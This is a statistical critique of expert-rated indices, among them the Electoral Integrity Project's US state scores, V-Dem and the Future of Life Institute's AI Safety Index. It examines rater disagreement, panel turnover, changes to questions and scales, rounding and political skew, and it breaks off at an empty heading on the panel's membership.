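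Reviewers who spread their grades widely also have more influence on the ranking. If one reviewer gives two companies a B and a D, and another gives them a C and a C+, the first company averages 2.5 and the second 1.65, although the reviewers disagree about which is better. Subtracting each reviewer's average grade would not fix this. An item response model could in principle, but the thirteen grades from A+ to F require twelve cutoffs per reviewer, and each reviewer gives only nine grades in a domain.

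Comparisons between domains are much weaker, because FLI assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, so different domains are graded partly by different people. FLI calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and the published grades there average 0.4 out of 4, compared with 1.0 for governance, the next lowest. The three leading companies average 1.2 for existential safety and 2.2 for governance, a gap of about a full grade. Their preparations for superhuman AI may be worse than their governance, the reviewers who graded those preparations may be stricter, or both.

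Severe grading alone probably doesn't explain a difference of a full grade, and the reviewers had good reason to give low marks, since they found that no company has an explicit strategy. But some of the difference could easily come from who graded the domain. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Reviewers who share that view will give low grades to companies that rely on interpretability, while a panel of interpretability researchers might grade the same evidence more generously.

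FLI could use its existing grades to check whether existential safety scores a full grade below governance because different panels graded them. If reviewers who graded both domains also put existential safety a full grade lower, differences between the panels do not explain the gap. The comparison would not show whether a reviewer's standard for a B is as demanding for controlling superhuman AI as for whistleblowing. SaferAI's ratings have a similar weakness, since one researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else.

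Averaging the reviewers' grades does not remove errors they all share. If the whole panel is too strict, every grade is too low but the ranking stays the same. The claim that no company deserves more than a C+ therefore depends on how strict the panel is, but Anthropic's first place does not. If the whole panel believes a misleading statement by one company, the ranking can be wrong too.

Raters may share a bias if they are pessimistic about the field as a whole. Some critics of democracy ratings argue that experts mark down their own countries because they believe democracy is declining worldwide. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined globally over the past decade. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half about the global trend before asking about their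 own country, so that the trend would be on their minds.

The experts rated their country's democratic trend on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). Those who had first considered the global trend rated it at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups also rated the trend in local restaurant quality, at 0.63 and 0.71 respectively, and this difference was statistically significant. In a separate analysis, the experts' earlier V-Dem ratings followed their views of their own country nearly twice as closely as their views of the world.

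This is moderately reassuring about V-Dem, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on democracy ratings as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak way to alter the mood of people who have thought about democracy for years. FLI's panel is too small for an experiment like this. Its reviewers are also judging preparations for a technology that does not yet exist, so their general expectations about AI could influence their grades more.

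## Why scores move when practice may not have changed

When a state or a company scores higher than last time, the obvious explanation is that it has improved. But a score can also rise because different people answered or because the questions changed. Instability is movement that comes from the raters, the questions or the arithmetic and not from the thing they rate. The restaurant critics can illustrate the possible causes:

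| Cause of the movement | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Few respondents | Only two critics reply, and one had a bad evening | An interval around the score |
| Different respondents | A lenient critic replaces a strict one | Scores from only the critics who took part both times |
| Changed questions or scoring | The questionnaire now asks about parking | Last year's visits, rescored under the new rules |
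| Letter-grade boundaries | The score slips from 80.1 to 79.9, and the grade from B to C | The number behind the letter |
| Real change | The restaurant hires a better cook | Evidence from outside the survey |

### When two people decide a score

In 2018 Washington ranked second among the fifty states and the District of Columbia, with a score based on two experts' answers. Norris and colleagues give it a score of 79, with a 95% confidence interval from 74 to 85. Wyoming also had two respondents, but its interval runs from 41 to 91, which is wider than the whole range of state scores, from 49 for Georgia to 83 for Vermont.

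Washington's score looks more precise only because its two experts happened to give similar ratings. With two respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of error almost equal to the gap between their ratings. If EIP used that formula, Washington's experts were about 6 points apart and Wyoming's about 26.

Two people can easily agree by chance, so the spread in states with many respondents is a safer guide. The intervals for California, New York and Texas imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that spread, a score from two respondents has a margin of ±14. Washington's score could then be anywhere from 65 to 93, and its rank from first to about 25th.

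The same spread shows how far a score can move when nothing has changed. Suppose a state's elections are equally good in two years, and EIP hears from a fresh set of similar experts each time. In 95% of cases, the change will be within these limits:

| Experts in each survey | Change by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±20 points |
| 9 | ±9 points |
| 22 | ±6 points |
| 66 | ±3 points |

These limits allow for ordinary differences in how severely raters score, but not for a change in the kind of person who replies or in the mood at the time. EIP sent its invitations two weeks after the 2018 vote but only three days after the 2020 vote, when President Trump was disputing the result.

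*Electoral Integrity in the 2020 U.S. Elections* (Norris, 2020) left out four states with fewer than four respondents, so its ranking has 47 places. Two of them, South Dakota and West Virginia, had seven respondents each in 2018. The number of replies from a small state can therefore fall by more than half even when the national total rises, as it did from 574 to 789.

| State | 2018 score | 95% interval | Experts in 2018 | 2018 rank (of 51) | 2020 score | 2020 rank (of 47) |
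|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 79 | 74–85 | 2 | 2 | 88 | 2 |
| Iowa | 75 | 71–80 | 9 | 5 | 78 | Joint 24 |
| Wyoming | 66 | 41–91 | 2 | 22 | 79 | Joint 22 |
| Kentucky | 60 | 53–67 | 2 | 43 | 81 | Joint 15 |
| North Carolina | 58 | 53–62 | 22 | 46 | 78 | Joint 24 |
| Georgia | 49 | 44–53 | 14 | 51 | 74 | Joint 38 |

Kentucky's 21-point rise is weak evidence that its elections were run better. The national average rose by 13 points, so Kentucky rose only 8 points more than the average state. With two experts rating it in 2018 and perhaps four in 2020, chance alone could produce a change of up to 17 points.

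Washington and Wyoming kept their ranks, so their two experts may have judged well in 2018. But nobody could have known from the 2018 data that their scores would hold up better than Kentucky's.

### The questions and the scale changed too

All 47 states in the 2020 table (counting the District of Columbia) scored higher than in 2018, and the average rose from 66 to 79. Norris warns readers not to compare the two years' scores, because EIP had added statements to the index, bringing the total from 49 to 54. The new statements covered matters such as bribes to voters and harassment of women candidates.

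EIP also seems to have replaced a statement about internet voting with one about absentee voting, which averaged 4.5 out of 5. If experts would have rated internet voting 1, the swap alone would raise a 49-statement index by 1.8 points. But the appendix to Norris's report still lists internet voting, so readers can't be sure which statements went into the score.

The scale also changed, which Norris does not mention. In 2020 the three statements about district boundaries averaged 2.8, 2.3 and 2.1 out of 5. Their mean, 2.4, is 48% of the maximum, and Norris reports a score of 48. On the 2018 scale, which starts at 0, the same answers would score 35. The results for ten of the eleven stages fit this pattern to within a point, so EIP had apparently gone back to the older scale, which starts at 20. The formula for converting EIP's early reports, 1.25 × score − 25, also converts the 2020 scores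 to the 2018 scale.

The table below does this for four stages whose statements stayed the same or nearly the same:

| Stage | 2018 | 2020 as published | 2020 on the 2018 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral procedures | 77 | 91 | 89 |
| Electoral authorities | 73 | 87 | 84 |
| District boundaries | 37 | 48 | 35 |
| Results | 79 | 78 | 73 |

Wisconsin used the same districts in both elections, so its score for boundaries should have changed little. The score rose from 3 to 23, but on the 2018 scale it rose only from 3 to 4.

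Averaging the 2018 stage scores, weighted by the number of statements in each stage, gives the published overall score of 66. The same calculation for 2020 gives 76, but the published score is 79, and Norris's report contains no explanation for the difference. Converting 76 to the 2018 scale gives 70, which leaves only about four points of the published thirteen-point rise to be explained by the new statements, the new respondents and any real improvement.

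### What the state data can and can't show

Georgia offers the best evidence of a real change, because a documented event explains both the direction of the change and the stage of the election where it happened. Brian Kemp, the official in charge of the 2018 election, was also a candidate for governor, and experts gave the electoral authorities 33 out of 100. Georgia did not have that conflict of interest in 2020, and the score rose 42 points to 75 on the 2018 scale. The average state gained 11 points on the same nearly identical statements.

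Iowa and North Carolina are harder to interpret. In 2018 Iowa scored 17 points higher, with a combined margin of error of 6 points, so it had a clear lead among the kind of experts who replied. In 2020 both scored 78. If the same numbers of experts replied in 2020 as in 2018, chance would usually change the gap by no more than 9 points.

But the pair stands out because its gap vanished. The 47 states form 1,081 pairs, and some large gaps will close by chance. The new statements could also have favoured North Carolina.

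The scores for individual stages narrow the possibilities a little. On the 2018 scale, North Carolina's score for electoral procedures rose from 61 in 2018 to 91 in 2020, while Iowa's fell from 91 to 80. The four statements in that stage were the same in both years, so the new statements can't explain these changes. The data can't show whether North Carolina's officials had improved or a different group of experts had answered.

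Iowa did not redraw its districts between the two elections, so its score for boundaries should have stayed the same, but it fell from 90 to 66 on the 2018 scale. One of the three statements behind the score had changed. It was first about whether boundaries discriminated against some parties, and later about whether they discriminated against minority communities. This change may explain some of the fall, and the rest must come from the raters.

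To track changes over time, Norris instead recommends a single question that asks experts to rate their state's elections from 1 to 10. That rating fell in most states between 2016 and 2020, especially in Arizona, while the average index score rose from 64 to 79. Anyone relying on the index would conclude that American elections had improved greatly by 2020, even though the losing candidate tried to overturn that year's result.

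The 1-to-10 question is the better guide here, though it can't show what got worse. When EIP asked about specific changes since 2016, experts thought that early voting had become more convenient but that the parties were less willing to accept the election as fair.

Reporting mistakes can also create false changes. The text of the 2018 report describes Alabama as the worst state, followed by Alaska, Arizona and Arkansas, but these are the first four states in alphabetical order. In the report's own table, Georgia is last and Alabama is 42nd. *Electoral Integrity in the 2018 American Elections (PEI-US-2018)*, a short online summary by Norris, Garnett and Grömping, correctly places Florida and Georgia at the bottom. Alabama came 34th in 2020, so a reader who trusted the longer report's text would think it had risen from last place rather than 42nd.

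Norris and colleagues consider broad bands, such as "moderate" for scores from 50 to 59, more reliable than the scores themselves. Bands usefully hide small changes in the middle of a range, but they exaggerate small changes at the edges. For example, Norris and colleagues report as good news that the number of moderate states halved from 16 to 8 between 2016 and 2018, but their table shows only five states with scores from 50 to 59. The other three must be Kentucky, Nebraska and Texas, which the table lists at 60 and which were presumably just below 60 before rounding. If each of those three had scored half a point more, only five states would have counted as moderate.

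### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven reviewers graded six companies. FLI has since changed the panel, the indicators and the list of companies with every edition.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Changes to the panel** | – | 2 left, 1 joined | 2 joined | 2 left, 1 joined |
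| **Indicators** | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| **Companies** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
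| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The largest gains came in Summer 2025, when FLI also made its largest changes to the questions. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51. About 0.4 of that came from one domain, where its grade went from D+ to A- in seven months. In 2024 this domain was called transparency and communication, and it included lobbying and what company leaders told policymakers. FLI then renamed it information sharing, moved lobbying to the governance domain and added indicators such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions for its models. Anthropic may well have become more open, but reviewers were also grading it on different indicators.

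FLI moved lobbying back to information sharing in Winter 2025. Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from D to C-, and its information sharing grade fell from B to C. The move would produce both changes if the company's lobbying record lowered the grade of whichever domain included it. But Google DeepMind had also given FLI new details of its whistleblowing policy, which would raise its governance grade, and the published grades don't separate the two effects.

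Some score changes have no obvious cause. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still urging the company to publish a safety framework and carry out basic tests when it received the higher score. The edition with the higher score was the first in which FLI's evidence file included an explanation of Chinese regulation, and two new reviewers had joined the panel. Either change could have raised DeepSeek's grades, but both were still in place when the score fell.

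Scores may also move because reviewers are free to weigh the indicators as they like. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in Summer 2025 that this flexibility could make the grades inconsistent. A reviewer's priorities can change between editions.

### OpenAI's lost plus

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in Summer 2026 after its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. The Future of Life Institute marked the grade with a downward arrow. In the previous edition, OpenAI's score had risen by 0.21 when its grade went from C to C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 in 2026, more than twice as much as OpenAI's, but it kept its C and got no arrow.

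OpenAI narrowly lost its C+ because FLI rounds scores down. Earlier editions, which give domain scores as numbers, confirm that FLI rounds this way, since a 2.67 appears as a C+. If one reviewer had raised one of OpenAI's grades from C+ to B- in a domain with three reviewers, its overall score would have risen by 0.02, probably enough to keep the C+.

The arrow is also misleading because OpenAI improved relative to the other companies. The eight companies in both editions lost an average of 0.16 points. This decline is clearest in risk assessment, where FLI used the same six indicators both times. Six of the eight companies got a lower grade, and only Meta got a higher one. OpenAI fell from B to C+ in this domain even though FLI praises it for now leading the field there.

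Several companies may have tested their newest models less thoroughly. The new panel may also have been stricter, or reviewers may have expected more as models grew more powerful. FLI tells reviewers to use an absolute scale, but it publishes nothing that shows whether their standards stayed the same.

FLI's report also highlights Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025, so the old ranks meant little. The change in scores is more convincing, because Meta now leads xAI by 0.67 points. It is also consistent with Meta carrying out more evaluations than before and answering FLI's survey, which xAI, for the first time, did not answer. Whether a company answers the survey is a real change in behaviour, but in disclosure rather than testing.

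### What the missing intervals would show

The Future of Life Institute publishes no intervals and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how uncertain the scores are. Suppose that seven reviewers each gave OpenAI an overall grade, and that the standard deviation of those grades was 0.5. The margin on their average would be

2.45 × 0.5 / √7 = ±0.46.

The multiplier is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96 because seven grades give only a rough estimate of the true spread. OpenAI's 2.28 would have an interval from 1.82 to 2.74, or from a C- to a B-. The interval would show how much the score might depend on which seven people FLI happened to ask from a pool of similar experts. It wouldn't describe what AI experts in general think, because FLI did not choose its reviewers at random.

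The margin on the difference between two companies can be much smaller, because the same reviewers grade both and their severity largely cancels out. What matters is how closely the reviewers' grades for one company follow their grades for the other, which the correlation *r* measures. If the grades for each company have a standard deviation of *s*, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of

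*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

For seven reviewers and a spread of 0.5, this gives the following margins:

| Correlation between the two companies' grades | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.65 |
| 0.5 | ±0.46 |
| 0.8 | ±0.29 |
| 0.95 | ±0.15 |

The gap is therefore more certain than either company's own score only if the correlation is above 0.5. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, which would be a clear lead at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, which would not quite be a clear lead even at 0.8. FLI could calculate the actual correlations from grades it already has.

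### How to make the scores steadier

EIP's minimum of four respondents per state is too weak, though it is better than publishing scores from two. With a standard deviation of 10 points, four experts give a margin of ±10. A margin of ±5 takes about 16 experts, and only ten states had that many in 2018.

Raters of AI companies face a similar problem. If scores have a spread of 0.5, FLI would need about 18 reviewers for a margin of ±0.25, using a multiplier that allows for a small panel. Recruiting them would be hard, since the grading sheets for 2026 run to 85 pages. In Winter 2025, FLI required only three reviewers per domain. With three reviewers, the multiplier rises to 4.3 and the margin on a domain score would be ±1.24, more than a full letter grade.

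If FLI can't find more reviewers, it should at least publish how much the existing ones disagree. It could give the standard deviation for each company without revealing who gave which grade. The Summer 2026 report is less detailed than its predecessors because it gives domain results only as letters.

Keeping some of the same raters makes changes over time easier to interpret. Six of the eight reviewers from Winter 2025 graded the companies again in Summer 2026. Suppose those six gave OpenAI an average of 2.25 both times, and the two who left had given it 2.50. If the new reviewer agreed with the six, OpenAI's score would fall from 2.31 to 2.25 without anyone changing their mind. That is twice the fall that removed the plus from OpenAI's grade. FLI could rule this out by publishing the change in scores from the six returning reviewers alone.

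New questions require a different check, in which reviewers apply them to the old evidence. FLI added indicators on major safety incidents and military use in Summer 2026, and Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Suppose its score fell from 1.4 to 0.8. If reviewers regraded the 2025 evidence with the new indicators and gave it 0.9, the new questions would account for 0.5 of the 0.6-point drop, and what happened since would account for 0.1. The reviewers would have to disregard what they had learned in the meantime, which is difficult when the events are well known. Regrading two or three companies would probably be enough to show whether the new indicators affect scores.

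FLI ran a simpler check of this kind in 2024. It considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, decided against it, and reported that the decision did not affect the ranking.

EIP has its experts' answers to every statement, so it could recalculate the 2018 and 2020 state scores on a single scale, using only the statements that appeared in both surveys. Any remaining change would have to come from the experts or the elections.

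## Political skew in the raters, the questions and the results

Adding raters makes a score steadier, but it does not correct a lean that most of them share. Skew is a systematic tilt of scores for or against one side in politics or policy. People who suspect it usually call a rating "biased", which can mean three things.

Suppose a town's vegetarian restaurants score ten points lower than its steakhouses. The critics may dislike vegetarian food and mark it down however well the kitchen cooks it. The questionnaire may ask about the quality of the meat, so that even a critic who loves vegetables has to give a low score. Or the vegetarian restaurants may simply be worse. The same explanations apply to elections, and they predict different things:

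| Claim | Example | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The raters lean | Democratic scholars mark down states that Republicans run | Raters from different camps score the same state differently |
| The questions lean | The survey asks more about access to voting than about fraud | The gap changes with the choice of questions |
| One side performs worse | Republicans draw less fair districts | The gap survives a change of raters and questions |

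All three can be true at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

### Scores by party control

Norris and colleagues compared American states by which party controlled the lower house of the legislature. Their averages combine the 2016 and 2018 surveys.

| Stage | Democratic house | Republican house | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | 57 | 41 | 16 |
| District boundaries | 45 | 30 | 15 |
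| Electoral authorities | 80 | 70 | 11 |
| Electoral procedures | 84 | 75 | 10 |
| Voter registration | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Campaign finance | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Party registration | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Voting process | 72 | 67 | 5 |
| Vote count | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| Campaign media | 59 | 55 | 3 |
| Results | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| **Overall index** | 69 | 62 | 7 |

(Rounding explains why some gaps are a point off.)

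The electoral laws and district boundaries stages have the largest gaps, but they contain only six of the 49 statements. Weighting each stage by its number of statements gives an overall gap of 6.8 points, and leaving out those two stages reduces it only to 5.6. Republican-run states would therefore score lower even if the Electoral Integrity Project (EIP) had not asked about gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party.

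When Norris and colleagues sort the states by the governor's party instead, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Legislatures write election laws and, in most states, draw the districts, so the gap should shrink if the scores reflect what each party did. This is weak evidence that they do, because a biased expert would also know which institution to blame. Republican-run states also differ from Democratic ones in region, wealth and history, any of which could affect how they run elections.

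The gap persisted in 2020. In the scores that Norris published that year, the 19 states with a Democratic lower house average 83 and the 25 with a Republican one average 76. These averages exclude the District of Columbia, Nebraska (whose legislature is officially nonpartisan) and Alaska (where a coalition ran the house). The 7-point gap is equivalent to about 9 points on the 2018 scale.

District boundaries are a good test of whether experts favour one party, because both parties draw unfair maps. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled on two congressional maps together, one drawn by North Carolina's Republicans and one by Maryland's Democrats. In the 2020 survey, experts gave Maryland 52 for boundaries, slightly above the national average of 48. They gave North Carolina 32, even though it had by then redrawn its map after a state court intervened.

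That looks lenient toward Maryland, though some of the experts may have had its state legislature in mind rather than its eight seats in Congress. Scores for other states show that the experts were evidently not just scoring the party in charge. Illinois, where Democrats drew the maps, scored a below-average 41. The best score, 73, went to Iowa, where nonpartisan staff draw the maps and Republicans controlled the legislature.

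### The test of partisan raters

In 2020, Norris checked for political lean more directly by asking the experts which party they supported. Norris compared their answers with how they rated elections in their own state, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). Democrats, independents and Republicans gave similar ratings.

Norris also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. The estimated effect of party was 0.04 points per step from one party group to the next. The *p*-value was 0.73, meaning that an effect at least this large would occur by chance 73% of the time if party made no difference. The experts' economic and social views did not matter either. Only race did, with white experts rating their state 0.45 points higher.

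The analysis included 575 of the 789 experts, enough to rule out a large average difference between the parties. Democrats and Republicans are two steps apart on the party scale, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.3 to +0.5 points. On a 100-point scale, Republicans would rate their state between about 3 points lower and 5 points higher than similar Democrats.

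However, the regression estimates the effect of party while holding the experts' economic and social views constant. Most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, so this removes much of what people mean by a partisan lean. The simple comparison of the three groups does not control for those views, and it found no significant difference, which makes the result more convincing.

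A more serious limitation is that Norris tested one general question, not the index. Two experts can both give their state an 8 on that question while disagreeing about whether postal ballots are vulnerable to fraud or whether minority voters face extra difficulties. Those disagreements would affect the index, which adds up responses to 54 statements on specific issues like these, but would not affect the test.

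The test also did not ask whether experts favour states that their own party runs. In this invented example, both groups do so by two points:

| | State run by Democrats | State run by Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic experts | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Republican experts | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If experts give 9 to states run by their own party and 7 to states run by the other, their scores are biased by party. Norris's test finds no effect of party when Democratic and Republican experts are each spread evenly over the two kinds of state, because both groups then give an average score of 8. But if four in five experts in every state are Democrats, Democratic-run states average 8.6 and Republican-run states 7.4, a skew the test would miss.

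With the same four-to-one ratio, experts would have to rate their own party's states about 12 points out of 100 higher than the other party's to produce the whole 7-point gap in the index. That would be a strong bias for people judging their own subject, but it is possible. EIP could check for it, because it asked the experts for their party and knows which party runs each state.

Republican political scientists may also differ a good deal from Republican voters. Norris cites a YouGov poll from late November 2020 in which 78% of Trump's voters had little or no confidence that the election was fair. Among her experts, 99% agreed that their state had counted the votes fairly, so hardly any of the Republican experts can have disagreed. Judges had dismissed almost three dozen lawsuits for lack of credible proof, and the experts were surely right about the count. But recruiting more Republican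 professors would not necessarily bring Republican voters' concerns into the survey.

### Whose idea of integrity the questions reflect

American parties disagree about what threatens an election. According to Norris and colleagues, Democrats stress voting rights and gerrymandering, while Republicans argue that preventing fraud is critical to public confidence. A questionnaire that covered only one of these concerns would produce skewed scores even if every expert were fair.

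EIP's questionnaire covers both. These are the average answers in 2020, where 5 is the most favourable:

| Concern | Statement (shortened) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Officials counted some fraudulent ballots | 4.4 |
| Fraud | Postal ballots were vulnerable to fraud | 4.4 |
| Fraud | Some fraudulent names were on the register | 4.2 |
| Access | Some form of absentee voting was easily available | 4.5 |
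| Access | Electoral laws restricted citizens' rights | 3.4 |
| Access | Some eligible citizens were missing from the register | 3.1 |
| Access | Citizens from communities of color had greater difficulty voting | 2.9 |

Even so, some statements treat one side's policy as a virtue. A state gets a higher score if postal ballots are easily available, so a state that restricts them to prevent fraud loses points. It can make up the loss only if experts think its postal ballots are safer as a result. (EIP has since dropped the statement on postal ballots from its worldwide index, for reasons unrelated to American politics.)

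The survey has no statement on whether officials check voters' identity, which many Republicans consider basic. Critics of identity checks can mark a state down for them under the statement on citizens' rights. Two scholars could therefore agree on what an identification law requires but give opposite answers, because one sees it as a restriction and the other as a safeguard.

The choice of questions affects the size of the partisan gap. The gap on the vote count, which is close to what worries Republicans, is 4 points, a quarter of the gap on electoral laws. An index based only on the vote count would make the two groups of states look almost the same. But Republican-run states do not score higher at any stage, so reweighting the stages could shrink the gap but not reverse it.

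EIP could also calculate separate scores for the statements on fraud and those on access. If Republican-run states did equally badly on both, the balance of the questions would not explain their lower scores.

Norris also takes a side on policy in her 2020 report, which recommends that Congress pass H.R.1, a bill to make voting easier and limit gerrymandering that the House had passed in 2019 with no Republican votes. The recommendation follows from the main problems the experts identified, and it does not make the scores wrong. But a Republican who already distrusts the survey will see it as confirmation, much as the row over North Carolina convinced some people that EIP was a partisan project.

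### Whether experts have become gloomier

Raters can also lean toward pessimism. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that this may explain part of the apparent worldwide decline of democracy. They compared experts' ratings with more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found that the ratings had fallen in recent years while the indicators showed little decline.

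*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two explanations that Little and Meng consider. Would-be autocrats may have become subtler, so that they do damage but still lose elections as often as before and break no obvious rules. Or the media may have warned so often about threats to democracy that experts now judge the same conduct more harshly. Little and Meng think both may be at work but lean toward the second.

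Researchers at V-Dem, whose ratings were the main target, replied that objective indicators cover only part of what makes a country democratic. A government can weaken the courts and the press while still holding elections it might lose. This is a good reason not to rely on such indicators alone, but it does not show that the experts' standards have stayed the same. V-Dem later ran an experiment that provides better evidence on that point. Experts who had first thought about the global trend rated their own country about the same as other experts did.

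Most of the people who wrote *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* belong to Bright Line Watch, a group that political scientists formed in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy. They admit that if experts are alarmist, they "might be a part of" the problem. Their surveys go to about 10,000 political scientists at American universities, of whom 500 to 1,000 usually reply. They used the replies to look for several signs of the bias that Little and Meng suspect:

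- Experts who answered many of the surveys might be more worried than those who answered only one or two. They were not.
- Experts who spend time on Twitter might absorb its pessimism. In October 2022 those who used it without posting much about democracy rated American democracy at 68 out of 100, those who posted about it at least weekly at 66, and those who did not use it at 65.
- V-Dem might recruit pessimists. In mid-2023 experts whom V-Dem had invited to take part gave higher ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries. Those willing to take part gave higher ratings to all 13.
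- Experts might be gloomier than the public. They consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher.

These results count against the idea that the ratings come from a particularly alarmed group of scholars. Little and Meng also helped design the questions about V-Dem, which makes that test fairer than most replies to critics. But V-Dem had invited only 60 of the 544 experts who answered, so the test had few cases.

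The first three tests compare experts with other experts, so they can't detect a bias that the whole profession shares. The public is not a neutral standard either. The surveys also began only in 2017, and Little and Meng think the bias may have started earlier. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results do not directly refute Little and Meng.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. V-Dem's average democracy score across countries has changed little since 1990, and its trend closely resembles the one in Little and Meng's indicators. The most alarming claims come from counting people instead of countries, so that a decline in India, with almost 18% of the world's population, outweighs improvements in many small countries. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count people or countries, not about the experts.

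Bright Line Watch asks experts and a sample of the public whether the United States meets 30 democratic principles, such as unbiased districts and fraud-free elections. It does not ask the experts which party they support, but across these principles, the share of experts who answer favourably has a correlation of about 0.80 with the share of Democrats who do. The correlation with Republicans' answers was moderate at first, fell sharply in late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, and partly recovered in late 2022.

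A correlation like this means that experts and Democrats see the same strengths and weaknesses, but one group may still be more worried than the other. If 90%, 50% and 10% of experts thought the country met three principles, and 55%, 35% and 15% of Democrats did, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though Democrats were much gloomier about the first.

The experts may agree more with Democrats because most of them are Democrats, as most American academics are. It could also be that Democrats were right more often. After the 2020 election, the share of Republicans who believed that elections were free of major fraud fell to 18%, while experts became much more worried that losing politicians would not concede. The courts had found no credible evidence of fraud, and Trump had refused to concede. On these two principles, the experts diverged from Republicans' views because they followed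 the evidence.

That defence does not cover all 30 principles. During the same period the experts became less worried about the government using its agencies against political opponents. A Democrat had just won the presidency, and the correlation cannot show whether the government behaved better, the experts trusted their own side more, or both.

### The side the Future of Life Institute takes

The relevant divide in AI policy is mostly over how strictly governments should regulate the technology, and it does not follow party lines. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) firmly supports stricter regulation. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States.

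FLI also organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that companies can develop superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Obama. But AI researchers still disagree about the statement, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes deep divides in the field.

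Endorsing this statement earns credit in the index's information sharing domain, where four of the ten indicators concern a company's public positions or its cooperation with FLI:

| Indicator | What earns credit | Where companies stand |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engagement | Helping to bring about AI safety laws | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a safety bill in Illinois; a trade group that includes Google and Meta opposed it |
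| Superintelligence Statement | Endorsing it | Z.ai's chief executive signed; no other company's leadership did |
| Communication about extreme risks | Leaders who acknowledge and explain them | Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%; Mistral's calls such warnings a distraction |
| FLI's survey | Answering it | Five of the nine companies did |

According to the Future of Life Institute, an A on the grading scale describes a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". A company with neutral positions on regulation fits the description of a C. A developer that tested its models impeccably and published everything could therefore still fall short of an A if it stayed out of politics.

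There is a reasonable case for rating companies on their lobbying. If a company says it would welcome strict testing and then pays a trade group to fight a law requiring it, readers should know. FLI also argues that AI developers have unusual expertise and credibility when they advise governments. But people can oppose a bill because they think it is badly written. Whether they are right is a political question, and AI safety experts have no special authority to settle it.

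Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, takes the opposite view of the lobbying. In remarks in FLI's evidence file, he argues that some large companies use exaggerated fears of AI to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. If he is right, reviewers who credit Anthropic for supporting regulation are rewarding it for protecting its market. Both Mensch and the companies that support the rules have an obvious commercial interest in their positions.

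Military use is another politically loaded indicator. Someone who thinks democracies need the best military AI will judge a defence contract very differently from someone who opposes all such work. Reviewers gave military use explicit weight only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". Yet Anthropic had lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, while xAI promises to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints". Applying a criterion to only one company does more damage than a political lean in the criterion itself, because it can change how the companies rank.

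### Who sits on the panel

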